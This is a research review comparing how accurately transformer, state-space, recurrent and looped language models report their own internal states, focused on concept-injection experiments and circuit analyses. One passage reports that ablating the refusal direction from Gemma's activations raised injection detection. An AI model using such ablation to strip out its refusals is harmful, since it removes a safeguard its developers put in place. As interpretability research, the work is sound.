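# Comparing introspective accuracy across transformer, recurrent and state-space language models

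## What is introspective accuracy, and how do these language models differ?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. When asked about itself, it usually answers, for example that it is fairly sure of a date, that it had a rhyme scheme in mind, or that it would refuse a certain request. Introspective accuracy is how often such reports about the model's own internal state or behaviour are correct, beyond what guessing or reading its own text would achieve. This comparison matters because models train on large amounts of human writing, in which people often describe their own thoughts. A model can imitate those descriptions fluently, and sometimes correctly, even when its words have no connection to what happened inside it.

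Researchers have run nearly all their tests of introspective accuracy on transformers, the dominant design for language models. State-space models, recurrent networks, hybrids and looped transformers store or process information differently, so their reports about themselves might be more or less accurate. Comparing these designs requires a working definition of introspection and knowing where each design keeps its internal states.

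### Definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a deliberately light definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They apply the definition to two cases involving Google's Gemini models. In one, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then said its creative process included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini cannot read aloud, and its account most likely comes from how human writers talk about their work, so the report does not meet the definition.

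The other case concerned sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote a plain fact about large land animals and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote something about hordes and quivering scents and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan consider this enough to count as introspection, because the temperature influenced the answer through the sentence.

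Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, disagree and offer a good counterexample. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person reads it and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the model must learn about its internal state through a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an everyday human example, since people know they are hungry without watching how they behave.

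They also reran the temperature task on four GPT and Gemini models. When told to write a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always judged their temperature high, and when told to write a factual one, they judged it low, whatever the real setting. A model was also no better at judging its own temperature than another model given the same prompt and sentence. In practice, privileged access means that a model reports facts about itself more accurately than another model with the same outside information.

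A stricter list comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and sets four criteria for what the paper calls introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the model's description of its internal state is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it the phrase is accurate but not grounded.
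- Internality: the influence runs inside the network and not through text that the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model has internally registered the fact about its own state before or while it reports it, and is not merely putting an impulse into words.

The fourth criterion is that the model represents its thought as a thought. Suppose experimenters stimulate neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then add "love" because the stimulation made that word more likely. This answer is correct, grounded and internal, but the network may never have represented the thought as a thought. Lindsey concedes that the experiments do not directly show such a representation. To work around this problem, experimenters ask whether the model notices anything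 unexpected, because answering yes or no requires a step beyond producing the word.

Gemini's temperature reports are grounded and sometimes accurate, but they fail the internality criterion. Introspective accuracy is a weaker standard than Lindsey's full list of criteria. It discounts guesses and anything the model could have read off its own text, but a high score doesn't establish whether the model meets the fourth criterion.

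### Inside a transformer

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. A forward pass is one run of these vectors through all the layers, from the input to a prediction of the next token. The vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so the stream accumulates the outputs of all the layers so far.

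*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the usual source for this view. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that components in different layers share. Because later layers read whatever is in the stream, experimenters can intervene simply by adding something to it at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and the scores into probabilities. It then draws a token, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass.

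Attention moves information between token positions. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, each attention head reads from the residual streams at positions up to the current one and writes the result into the current stream. The head uses a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights.

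The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text goes on, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token. Gu and Dao (2023) argue in *Mamba* that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context at all.

### State-space models, other recurrent networks and hybrids

A state-space layer keeps no such record. It has a recurrent state, a memory of fixed size that it updates at each token and carries forward. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write the update schematically, for one layer, as:

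```
s_t = A_t s_(t-1) + B_t x_t
y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t
```

Here `s_t` is the state after token t and `x_t` is the input at that token, which the layer computes from the residual stream. `A_t` sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, `B_t` how the new input enters it, and `C_t` what the layer reads out of it. `D_t` passes the input straight to the output. The output `y_t` goes back into the residual stream after further processing.

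Substituting the first line into itself shows that an earlier token j contributes `A_t A_(t-1) … A_(j+1) B_j x_j` to the state at token t, so every step after j rescales its contribution. If A were 0.9 at every step, a token's contribution would shrink to 35% of its original size after ten more tokens and to 0.5% after fifty. The state is the sum of all these contributions and doesn't store them separately.

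Gu and Dao's Mamba is a state-space model in which these quantities depend on the current input. In its predecessors they were the same at every token, so a layer could not keep a name while letting a filler word fade. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) explains that in Mamba-2 a decay factor between 0 and 1 serves as `A_t`. The layer retains its past when this factor is near 1 and erases it when the factor is near 0. A Mamba model still has a residual stream, which Wang and Reid describe as local to each token, while they describe the state as a compression of everything up to that token. An experimenter can therefore examine or intervene on either the stream or the state.

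RWKV (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) is a recurrent language model whose central mechanism approximates attention with a running state. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the seventh version.

Gated DeltaNet, which *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced as an improvement on Mamba-2, is a recurrent layer whose state works like a lookup table that it can correct entry by entry. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use this form of it:

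```
S_t = α_t S_(t-1) (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ
y_t = S_t q_t
```

The state `S_t` is now a matrix, `I` is the identity matrix, and `q_t`, `k_t` and `v_t` are a query, a key and a value, much as in attention. The factor `α_t`, between 0 and 1, slightly shrinks the whole state. The bracketed term changes only what is stored under the current key, multiplying it by `1 − 2β_t`, so the old entry is erased when `β_t` = 0.5. The last term writes the new value under that key, and the query then reads from the state. Mamba-2 has no equivalent of the bracketed term, and its decay shrinks old content regardless of its key.

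Merrill and colleagues estimate that one standard attention layer in a seven-billion-parameter model needs 512 MiB for its cache at about 32,000 tokens, while one layer of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network, needs about 1 MiB at any text length. With so little memory, recurrent networks struggle to copy and recall passages exactly.

Hybrid models try to combine the strengths of both designs by interleaving attention layers with recurrent or state-space layers. Olmo Hybrid, from the Allen Institute for AI, puts one attention layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers. Hybrids are no longer unusual. *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, lists Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear among those with Gated DeltaNet layers, and IBM's Granite 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano among those with Mamba layers. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the leading closed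 models are hybrids. The post gives about even odds, labeled as a guess, that one of the top three uses recurrent layers.

### Looped transformers and the two meanings of recurrence

A looped transformer applies the same layers several times to each token before predicting the next one. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, a looped transformer with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameter versions. Ouro sends each token through its entire stack of layers up to four times, and a small trained gate can end the process early on easy tokens.

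*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeats only its middle layers. Two layers prepare the input, four form the loop and two produce the output, so 32 loops give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The loop starts from random numbers and receives the prepared input again on every round, which keeps the process stable.

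Mamba and Huginn are both called "recurrent", but in different senses. Mamba is recurrent across tokens, meaning that each layer runs once per token and passes its state to the next token. Geiping and colleagues describe Huginn as "recurrent in depth rather than time", meaning that the same layers run repeatedly on one token. The results of these loops reach later tokens through attention, as in any transformer, and through the text the model generates. A looped transformer therefore still has a key-value cache, usually a bigger one, because standard implementations store separate keys and values for every loop (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). Geiping and colleagues call the vector passed from loop to loop a "state", but it is a residual stream, so the term "recurrent state" is best kept for the memory that passes from token to token.

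### Three tests

In concept injection, the experimenter plants a known state in the model and asks the model about it. This requires a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) that represents a concept. Lindsey obtains one for "bread" by giving the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recording the residual stream at one layer just before the reply, and subtracting the average of the same recording for many other words. In a new conversation, the experimenter tells the model that someone may inject thoughts into it, then multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the residual stream. The experimenter asks whether the model notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and identified the injected concept in about 20% of trials. The place where the vector is added,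 called the injection site, is nearly always the residual stream at some layer in a standard transformer. In a Mamba model the experimenter can also inject into the recurrent state, and in a looped transformer the experimenter can also choose the loop.

In a self-prediction test, researchers ask a model what it would do in a hypothetical situation, then put it in that situation and compare its prediction with its behaviour. As a control, a second model trained on the first one's behaviour also predicts what the first will do. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) summarises the best-known result, by Binder and colleagues, in which the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second could. Lindsey prefers to call this ability self-modelling, because it concerns facts about behaviour and not a current internal state. The test doesn't require reading or changing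 the model's activations, so the procedure is the same for every architecture.

In confidence reporting, researchers ask a model how likely its answer is to be right, or whether it knows the answer. They score the replies with measures of calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. This method also works on any model that can answer questions.

### Detection, identification and the trap of the willing yes

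Concept injection yields two separate results. Detection means that the model says something was injected. Identification means that it names the right concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of open models in which another language model grades the replies, defines four rates:

| Rate | Share of trials in which |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | the model reports an injection, when there was one |
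| False-positive rate | the model reports an injection, when there was none |
| Introspection rate | the model reports the injection and also names the concept |
| Forced identification rate | the model names the concept after the evaluator has already written "Yes, I detect an injected thought" for it |

A detection rate can only be interpreted alongside the false-positive rate. Suppose a model answers yes in 40 of 100 trials with an injection and in 42 of 100 trials without one. Its detection rate is 40%, compared with Claude's 20%, but it answers yes about four times in ten whether or not there is an injection, so these results are no evidence that it can detect one. The two-point difference is noise, since the standard error of the difference is about seven points with samples of this size. Establishing a real effect of a few points would take many more trials. A model that answers yes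 in 20 of the 100 injection trials and in none of the clean ones has a lower detection rate, but its results are much better evidence of detection.

If the first model names the right concept in 15 of its 40 yeses, its introspection rate is 15%, but it still has not detected anything. The steering vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model that would claim an injected thought anyway will tend to name the injected word. Forced identification tests only this naming step. A high score shows that the injected concept can reach the model's output, but not that the model detected it, because the evaluator supplies the "yes".

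According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the base version of Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, reported an injected thought about as often without an injection (42.3% of trials) as with one (roughly 40%). A base model has only been through pre-training, so it has learned to continue text of every kind but has not been specifically trained to answer questions as an assistant. Given a transcript in which a researcher asks about injected thoughts, it continues with a plausible reply, such as "yes".

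Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce good replies from example conversations word by word. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, so unlike SFT it also shows the model what not to say. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for its own attempts, often comes last. For OLMo-3.1-32B, a transformer whose developers released a copy after each stage, false positives in the injection test fell to about zero only with DPO.

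## What has concept injection shown in ordinary transformers?

Researchers need ordinary transformers as a baseline for judging how well a Mamba model or a looped transformer reports injected concepts. That baseline comes from one set of experiments on Anthropic's closed Claude models and a growing number of replications on open models. Several transformers can report that an injection took place while almost never claiming one on trials without an injection, but they are much worse at naming the concept. How often they correctly report an injection depends heavily on its layer and strength, the wording of the prompt and the model's post-training.

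### Lindsey's protocol and the Claude results

Lindsey chose 50 words at random, including "bread", "dust" and "secrecy", and computed a steering vector for each. A trial then has four steps:

1. The experimenter explains the injections and tells the model to expect one on half of the trials. After a scripted "Ok" from the model, the experimenter announces "Trial 1" and asks about injected thoughts.
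2. From the line break before "Trial 1" to the end of the model's answer, the experimenter adds the vector at the same layer that supplied it.
3. On clean trials the experimenter keeps everything else the same and adds no vector.
4. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges the answer. A successful answer is coherent, says yes, names the concept, and says yes before the concept word appears.

The rule about word order enforces Lindsey's internality criterion. In one trial with a late-layer vector for "amphitheaters", Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything. It then used the word while describing its normal state, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. The trial counts as a failure because the model reported a detection only after using the word.

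Lindsey repeated the procedure across layers and strengths. Opus 4.1 did best with injection about two thirds of the way through the network, at strengths 2 and 4, where it succeeded about 20% of the time. Opus 4 roughly matched this rate. Most other layers gave lower rates. None of the nine production Claude models gave a false positive in 100 clean trials. The true false-positive rate could still be up to about 3%, but that is far below 20%.

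Concept injection works only within a narrow range of strengths. With a weak vector, the model usually reports nothing. With a strong one, it shows what Lindsey calls "brain damage". Under a strong "dust" vector, for example, Opus 4.1 described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and at still higher strengths its text became garbled. Detection depends on the vector's meaning as well as its size. Random vectors had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8 before the model detected any of them, and even then it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

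Lindsey tested whether the vector might simply make the model more likely to talk about bread, with a yes answer being the easiest way to reach the topic. The test added a line inviting the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. The same vectors did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions. *Introspection or entropy*, a LessWrong post, raises another possible explanation, which is entropy, the spread of a model's next-word probabilities. Explaining the experiment to the model does seem important. When Lindsey only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept.

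Claude cannot be used in an architecture comparison. Anthropic has not disclosed its architecture, size or training data, so nobody outside the company could build or choose a recurrent model to match it. Outside researchers also cannot add vectors to its activations. Lindsey ran the tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% rate is a poor guide to current Claude models. Apart from the two Opus models, which scored highest, Lindsey found no strong relation between a Claude model's general ability and its score.

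### Detection in Gemma and Qwen

Open models give outside researchers the access to activations that concept injection requires. The fullest study of concept injection in these models is *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Uzay Macar and colleagues, who worked mainly with Gemma3-27B and checked how well their results held up in the larger Qwen3-235B. They extended Lindsey's list to 500 concepts and ran 100 injection trials on each. With injection at layer 37 of 62 and strength 4, Gemma detected the injection in 38.2% of trials on average and gave no false positives. This rate is not directly comparable with Claude's 20%, which counts only trials where the model also identified the right concept.

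Detection rates varied widely between words. Gemma detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. It detected "garlic" every time, but never "silk" or "mirrors". Gemma generally did best on concrete, sensory words, whereas Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". A word list that suits one model may therefore put another at a disadvantage, even when both are transformers.

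Macar and colleagues also varied the prompt. Neither model gave false positives with the original wording, a version that offered another topic, or a version that said injections were rare and asked for caution. Qwen had the higher detection rates. When the prompt left out the injection set-up, or described injections as something on the tip of the tongue, both models detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms. Calling the question "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report a thought about apples without any injection, so the reported 0% false-positive rate applies to trial numbers from 1 to 10.

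Smaller and newer models show some ability too. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) covers six Llama and Gemma-4 models, and every model above one billion parameters scored above chance. On a task that involved comparing injection strengths, Gemma-4 models with roughly 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters scored about 85%, 90% and 95%. The task differs from Lindsey's, so these scores can't be compared with the detection rates. But the scores rose with model size, so an effect of size could be mistaken for an effect of architecture.

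### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar and colleagues then looked for the parts of Gemma that produce its "yes" answers. Besides attention, each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Replacing the layer-45 MLP's output with its average from runs without injection cut the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any MLP. Removing whole attention layers one at a time made little difference.

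The researchers used transcoders to examine the MLPs. A transcoder is a separately trained approximation of an MLP, made of many units called features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable pattern. They found a two-stage circuit.

Evidence carriers are features in the layers just after the injection. They become more active as the injected vector gets stronger, and different carriers respond to different directions. Some match the concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is "granite". Others respond to interjections and abrupt changes of topic. Hundreds of thousands of these features each contribute a little.

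Gates are features in later layers that push the answer towards "No". They are most active when there is no injection, and their activity falls as the injected vector gets stronger, whether it points in the concept direction or the opposite direction. The carriers suppress the gates. Once gate activity is low enough, the default "No" weakens and the model can report an injection.

Direct interventions support this account. When the researchers reset the leading gates to their clean values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into clean ones, Gemma falsely reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. Removing features that push the answer towards "Yes" had no meaningful effect. Detection in Gemma therefore seems to work mainly by suppressing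 a default denial.

Naming the injected concept relies on a largely different mechanism from detecting the injection. Resetting the gates lowered forced identification only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection also peaked with injection in the middle layers, while forced identification kept improving towards the late layers, where few layers remain between an injected "bread" vector and the output word "bread".

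The circuit evidence comes from one model family and depends on how closely the transcoders match the real MLPs. Macar and colleagues tested only transformers.

### Where in training detection appears

The main gate's characteristic response is much weaker in Gemma's base model, which claims an injection about as often on clean trials as on injected ones. To find the training stage at which a model begins to tell the two apart, Macar and colleagues tested the public checkpoint from each stage of OLMo-3.1-32B's training. They also ran short training experiments with 5,000 preference pairs. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, so zero means the model cannot tell injected trials from clean ones.

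| OLMo-3.1-32B model | Detection minus false positives (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Official SFT checkpoint | −11.5 |
| Official DPO checkpoint | +9.8 |
| SFT checkpoint, then more SFT on the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| SFT checkpoint, then DPO | +14.4 |
| SFT checkpoint, then DPO with preferred and rejected replies randomly swapped | +0.6 |
| SFT checkpoint, then DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 |
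| Base model, then DPO with no SFT | +8.4 |

Discrimination between injected and clean trials is absent from the base and SFT models and first appears with DPO. The negative scores mean that yes answers were more common on clean trials than on injected ones. One possible reason is that injection garbles some answers, and the judge counts garbled answers as no.

The effect of DPO seems to come from the contrast between a better and a worse reply, and the model has to be trained to prefer the better one. Training it only to imitate the same preferred replies doesn't help. The topic of the data matters surprisingly little. DPO on code alone added 8.3 points and DPO on multilingual data alone added 14.9, though neither dataset is about introspection. Macar and colleagues did not find out why this kind of contrast has this effect.

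The OLMo effect is modest, however. The official DPO checkpoint both detected and named the concept in only 3.5% of trials. The study's own DPO runs on the Gemma base model reached +4.6 points at best, while Google's finished model scored +38.2, so something besides DPO in Google's post-training probably contributes to Gemma's ability.

Post-training can also hide the ability it helps to create. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and many also learn to deny having thoughts or inner states. Earlier research had traced refusal to a single direction in the activations, found by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. Macar and colleagues removed this direction from Gemma's activations. At strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which Gemma both detected and named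 the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters also improved, by varying amounts, and removing a random direction generally did not help.

In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, the researchers trained five finished chat models to prefer replies that claimed some functional counterpart of inner states over replies that denied having any. Detection improved in all five at strength 2, with false positives near zero. Training for an emotional tone produced many false positives, so more expressive language does not explain the gain.

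They also added a constant vector, trained to make the model answer correctly, to the output of one of Gemma's MLPs. On 100 concepts outside the training set, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and successful naming by 54.7, again with no false positives. Gemma evidently had much more information about the injections than it normally reported. A low detection rate in another model of any architecture could likewise come from a trained tendency to deny detecting injections.

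### Detecting an injection without knowing the concept

The circuit in Gemma suggested that detecting an injected concept and naming it are separate processes. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald go further in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, arguing that the detection mechanism has little or no access to the concept, and that models name it correctly only because steering makes them likely to say the word.

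Lederman and Mahowald tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts. Counting only coherent answers, Qwen detected 3.6% to 53.9% of injections and Llama 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the injection layer. The rate of correctly naming the injected concept peaked at 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Neither model gave a false positive, but with only 30 clean trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-positive rates could still be several per cent. At many layers, Qwen also answered yes about as often when asked whether another model had received an injection, so Lederman and Mahowald focused on the other layers.

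Qwen seems to fall back on a typical noun when it misidentifies the injected concept. It said "apple" in 74.8% of the cases where it named a specific wrong concept. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant on average than the injected concepts. If a model had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses might instead be related words, such as "lake" or "water" for "ocean".

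Lederman and Mahowald then tried to change naming and detection independently. In one experiment, they replaced the model's scripted "Ok" with the concept word itself, so that, for example, "Bread." appeared before the question. For Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. The gain in naming exceeded the gain in detection at every layer in both models, and neither model gave a false positive. In another experiment, they stopped steering at the end of the question. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle and later layers.

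The timing of the guesses is consistent with this. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct guesses came about 15 words in with injection at layer 20 and about 43 words in with injection at layer 35, often well after the model had output "yes". Steering apparently has to continue for a while before it shifts the model's guess away from "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this with a 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people make up plausible explanations for mental processes they cannot observe.

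Lederman and Mahowald's results may also explain a failed replication. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, another LessWrong post, describes tests with two concepts at layer 84 of 126, roughly the relative depth at which Claude did best. In their data, Llama's detection rate was highest at layer 30 and only 4.3% at layer 70. A test of two concepts at layer 84 would probably find nothing even if Llama can detect injections at other layers.

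It is unclear whether models name injected concepts purely as a side effect of steering. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests models that process both images and text, and includes a control in which the model receives the vector but is not asked about its thoughts. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B fit Lederman and Mahowald's account. It reported 61% of concept injections, 9% of random injections and none on clean trials, but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% in the control. The results for Gemma-3-27B fit less well, because it named the concept in 31.3% of trials, more often than in the control. It also raised only three false alarms in 972 clean trials. Asking Gemma about its thoughts seems to make it more likely to name the concept, at least in this set-up.

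A model that cannot name the injected concept might also not know that its activations were altered. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that on Lindsey's trials "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are always true together. They separated the two by adding trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept, without any change to its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often labelled these trials as injections. Even when given a separate option for manipulation through text, they could not reliably distinguish it from injection.

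Singh and colleagues conclude that success at detecting injected concepts may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. The reports can still be accurate, since an injected state is unusual and the text gives the model no cue to it. But when architectures are compared, one model could have a higher detection rate because it is more sensitive to oddities of every kind, without having better access to its own activations.

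### Injection into earlier context

In Lindsey's main experiment, the steering continues while the model answers, so the model could be responding to an ongoing disturbance. Another experiment suggests that models can also use information about earlier states. Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident, but if Lindsey injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model tended to accept the word as its own. Since the visible text was the same in both cases, the answer must have depended on stored information about the earlier activations.

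Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, designed a test around this kind of memory. They steered the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (21 to 42 of 64) with a concept vector while the model processed a fixed opening exchange. Then they removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. The text was identical with and without steering, and the model generated nothing while the vector was active, so information about the concept could only reach its answer through the key-value cache.

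With a plain question, the probability that the model's next word would be "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so anyone reading the model's answers would have seen no sign of introspection. Adding a document that explained how a transformer can use its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, raised the probability to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. If the document had merely encouraged the model to say yes, it should have raised both probabilities substantially.

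Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the cache held information about which concept had been injected. They injected one of nine concepts, gave the model a numbered list of them and examined the probabilities of the digits. They shuffled the list five times, so a tendency to output the concept word could not produce the right number. They scored the results by mutual information, which measures how much the model's choice reduces uncertainty about the true concept. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, and guessing would give zero.

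The plain prompt gave 0.61 bits and the informative one 1.05 bits, about a third of the maximum. The best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the model picked "programming" 99.9% of the time when that concept was injected, but it never picked "cats" or "bread" when those were injected.

This is harder to explain by a mechanism that is insensitive to content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that information can persist in the cache, and affect the answer, without the model recognising it as information about itself. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their data cannot rule this out. Across their prompts, better detection went with better identification in Qwen-32B (a correlation of 0.68), but the correlation was not significant in either of two larger models.

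Much of the signal never reaches the output. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. In Qwen-32B the signal for "yes" appeared around layer 48, peaked near layer 60 and dropped sharply in the final two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in their two models on trials where the answer was no. Gates like Gemma's, which push towards "No" in late layers, are a plausible cause, but nobody has checked whether Qwen has them.

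The jump from 0.3% to 39.9% is specific to one model and one way of describing the experiment. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", Qwen-32B did best with meaningless filler text in place of the informative document. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on injected and clean trials, was 84% with the filler and about 70% with the document. In Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document lowered balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Comparing these models using a single prompt could therefore easily rank them in the wrong order.

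Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, examined how attention retrieves this kind of information. They showed a model ten labelled tokens, added a concept vector at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the altered token. They scored only the model's first output token, so they needed no judge. Average accuracy over six sets of labels was 54% for Qwen3-4B, 44% for Llama-3.1-8B and 66% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 10% for guessing a position at random. The researchers had kept the concepts that worked best in an earlier round, so these rates are higher than a random word list would give. Llama also reported a position in 37% of the trials where no vector was added.

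In each model, a group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers, at most about 4% of the total, influenced whether the model reported any position. One or two heads in a later layer then influenced which position it chose. At the end of the prompt, these later heads attended more to the token immediately after the altered one. When Zou and colleagues redirected that attention to another candidate, the model's answer tended to change accordingly, though less reliably in Gemma.

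Macar and colleagues had found no single attention head that mattered much for detection in Gemma3-27B. Both results can be right, because Zou and colleagues selected heads in groups, and their task requires the model to find a position as well as detect a change. The later heads in Zou and colleagues' study do this by looking up one earlier token among many, which a transformer can do because its cache keeps a separate entry for each token.

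## Why might recurrence change what a model can report about itself?

A recurrent layer keeps no separate entry for each earlier token, so it cannot look up an altered token the way the transformers in Zou and colleagues' experiment did. How much this matters depends on what the model has to report:

- An immediate report concerns a state that is still present while the model answers, as in Lindsey's main experiment.
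- A delayed report concerns a state that has ended before the question arrives, as in the test by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues.
- A report about a particular earlier position must also say where the state occurred, as in Zou and colleagues' task.

An immediate report doesn't require memory, because the injected vector is in the residual stream at the same token where the model answers "yes" or "no", and the later layers read it there. Transformers, Mamba models, hybrids and looped transformers all have a residual stream, so differences in memory matter only when there is a gap between the state and the report.

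### How a trace survives until the question

Suppose an experimenter injects a vector at layer 20 while a transformer reads token 50, and the model answers at token 150. The layers above the injection compute token 50's keys and values from the altered residual stream, and the cache keeps them unchanged. At token 150, an attention head can still read them at full strength, although it also divides its attention among the other tokens.

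In a recurrent model, the altered token enters the states of the layers above the injection, where it shares a fixed amount of space with everything else the model has read. What remains of it depends on the retention factor, the share of the old state that a layer keeps at each token (`A_t` in the update equation). If the factor were a constant r, the share left after n tokens would be r to the power n:

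| Retention factor | After 10 tokens | After 100 tokens | After 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Real models set the factor separately for each token and each channel (one component of the vector that the layer processes). Mamba computes it as exp(Δ_t A), where A is a negative number learned in training and Δ_t is a positive step size that depends on the current token. With A = −1, a step size of 0.01 gives a retention factor of 0.99, and a step size of 2 gives 0.14. The step size also scales how much of the new token enters the state, so a channel that takes in more of the new token keeps less of the earlier ones. After 100 tokens with a factor of 0.99, 37% of the trace is left, but if one of those tokens has a factor of 0.14 instead, only 5% is left. The content of the text between an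 injection and the question can therefore matter as much as its length.

*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. In a single layer, the influence of token s on the output at token t is at most a constant times exp(−κ(t − s)). The rate κ grows with log(1/A_max), where A_max is the largest retention factor in the layer. The proof assumes that every retention factor lies strictly between 0 and 1 and that the state's entries do not mix. Gated DeltaNet violates the second assumption, but its decay factor still shrinks the whole state at every token.

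This bound is weak over short delays. A channel with a factor of 0.9999 loses less than 10% of its contents over 1,000 tokens, so the theorem does not imply that Mamba forgets an injection within an ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues also hid a false statement in a long document and asked models for it afterwards. Mistral-7B, a transformer, retrieved it equally well from any position. Mamba-Codestral-7B did well when the statement was near the end and worse when it was near the beginning. The Mamba model is specialised for code, so architecture may not be the only reason for the difference.

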